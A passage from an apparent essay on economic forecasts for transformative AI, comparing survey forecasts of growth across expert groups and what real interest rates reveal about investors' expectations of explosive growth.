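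| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 to 9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 to 7.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5 to 7.1 |

Growth of 2.5 per cent is already higher than most official forecasts. Growth of 3.5 per cent would be close to the rate during the boom after the Second World War, but far below what Amodei expects. Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?* concludes that the two sides mostly agree once they have to make forecasts, "except where it matters most". The AI experts in the survey agree with the economists about this decade, and clearly differ from them only about the distant future if progress is rapid.

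The forecasts for rapid AI progress are hard to reconcile with that scenario. Economists expect that under it, 55 per cent of adults will still be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with about 62 per cent now. People would still be doing a large share of the work twenty years after machines became able to do most of it at the same cost. That is possible if firms adopt AI very slowly. In their written explanations, economists often compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

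Karger and colleagues point out that the survey displayed historical data prominently next to each question, which could also have pulled forecasts too close to the past trend. Only about 3 per cent of the experts they invited completed the survey, though giving more weight to under-represented economists hardly changed the results. The survey is good evidence that most economists don't expect explosive growth even from very capable AI, but weaker evidence that they have worked out what such AI would do.

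### What the disagreement is about

Cunningham argues that economists and AI insiders make different forecasts mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, not about economics. The two highest forecasts in his table support this, since they assume by far the most automation.

Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They found that disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 per cent of the variation in economists' forecasts of growth by 2030, while disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.3 per cent. Most of the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

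The two findings are compatible, because people's views of AI's progress affect their growth forecasts only if they think it matters for growth. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If one economist at 6.7 per cent and another at 20 per cent both thought rapid progress would raise growth by 1 percentage point, their forecasts would differ by only 0.13 points. If both thought it would raise growth from 2 per cent to 30, their forecasts would differ by 3.7 points. Cunningham's explanation may therefore hold among people who think very capable AI would transform the economy, but the economists in the survey mostly doubt that it would.

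Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of a related panel in February 2026. The panel's members gave rapid progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. This suggests that better AI will not quickly change economists' minds.

### Different starting points

Technologists and economists still disagree about AI after years of discussion. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author is sceptical of a radical break in history, reports that the two sides stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground. It suggests that they differ more in their starting beliefs than in their beliefs about AI.

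Forecasters who start from the steady 2 per cent growth trend will want strong evidence that AI is different, while those who start from the much longer record of accelerating growth will see the steady period as one phase that may end.

Suppose one person starts with a 2 per cent probability that explosive growth is coming and another with 50 per cent. Both then see a result that they agree is five times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. The first should move to 9 per cent and the second to 83 per cent. Both have reasoned correctly, yet they are further apart in percentage points than before. Several more results of that strength would bring them together, but growth statistics are unlikely to provide them soon, because a few more years of ordinary growth would fit both the first person's expectation that it will continue and the second's that AI will take time to spread.

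In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate, the economist Matt Clancy granted that past accelerations are a good reason to think another is possible. But he noted that people don't usually attribute those accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence, and that several transformative technologies since the Industrial Revolution had not brought explosive growth. That objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on how similar machine researchers are to earlier inventions, a question the growth models address directly.

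Neither side can claim much authority from past forecasts about AI. Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, while Naam thinks forecasters have repeatedly underestimated recent progress. Superforecasters earned their reputation in geopolitical tournaments, which are a poor test of skill at predicting growth in 2050. The median expert forecast is a sensible default for someone with no view of their own, but it isn't a reason to reject a direct measurement of how strong the AI research loop is.

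### The test from interest rates

Investors lose money if they are wrong, unlike people answering a survey. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore looked for investors' beliefs about AI in real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation.

If people expect to be much richer in the future, an extra dollar then will matter less to them than an extra dollar now, so they want to save less and borrow more. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. Expecting AI to kill everyone has the same effect, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to use the money. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that these beliefs should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection to AI. That makes bonds a broader test of these beliefs than the share prices of AI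 companies, which can rise just because investors expect those companies to take business from others.

In the standard theory, leaving out uncertainty and the risk of extinction,

real interest rate = ρ + θ × growth in consumption per person

where ρ (rho) measures impatience and θ (theta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and growth is 2 per cent, the rate is 3 per cent. If people were certain of 10 per cent growth, it would be 11 per cent.

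In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They inferred that either transformative AI is unlikely in that period or markets are badly underestimating it. In a later interview, Halperin said real rates still did not look particularly high.

Low rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect explosive growth, but they are much weaker evidence that investors consider it impossible. The table applies the same theory to a 30-year loan. In the explosive case, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year for twenty years and then by 30 per cent a year for ten.

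| Probability investors give to the explosive case | Real interest rate on a 30-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.3 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 5.1 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 11.7 per cent |

A 10 per cent chance barely changes the rate, because people save mainly for the outcomes in which they will need the money. Changes in government borrowing or in the number of people saving for retirement could easily hide an effect that small. A rise of one percentage point would be consistent with a probability of a little over a quarter, but also with many explanations unrelated to AI.

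The direction of the effect is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI only produced more of what people already buy, the theory would work well. But if it produced new goods, such as a drug that added twenty healthy years to life, people might save more now to afford them, which would lower rates.

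The theory also assumes that savers expect to share in the growth. In Korinek and Suh's model, full automation brings 18 per cent growth but cuts wages by about 85 per cent. A worker who expected that would have good reason to save as much as possible. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a related case in which the income that workers lose goes to whoever is wealthy when the technology arrives. Competition for that wealth there raises one-year interest rates to 10 to 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without it. If Maresca is right, low rates are even stronger evidence that few investors expect such a change soon.

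The argument from extinction is weaker, because it depends on people spending their savings when they expect a disaster. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of dying still has to plan for the other 80 per cent. Under the theory, even a 20 per cent chance of extinction within thirty years would raise the 30-year interest rate by less than one percentage point.

Markets could also be wrong. Investors who expect explosive growth can bet against long-term bonds, but the bet pays only once other investors change their minds, and until then it can lose money every year. Few funds can wait that long, so a well-informed minority might have little influence on bond prices.
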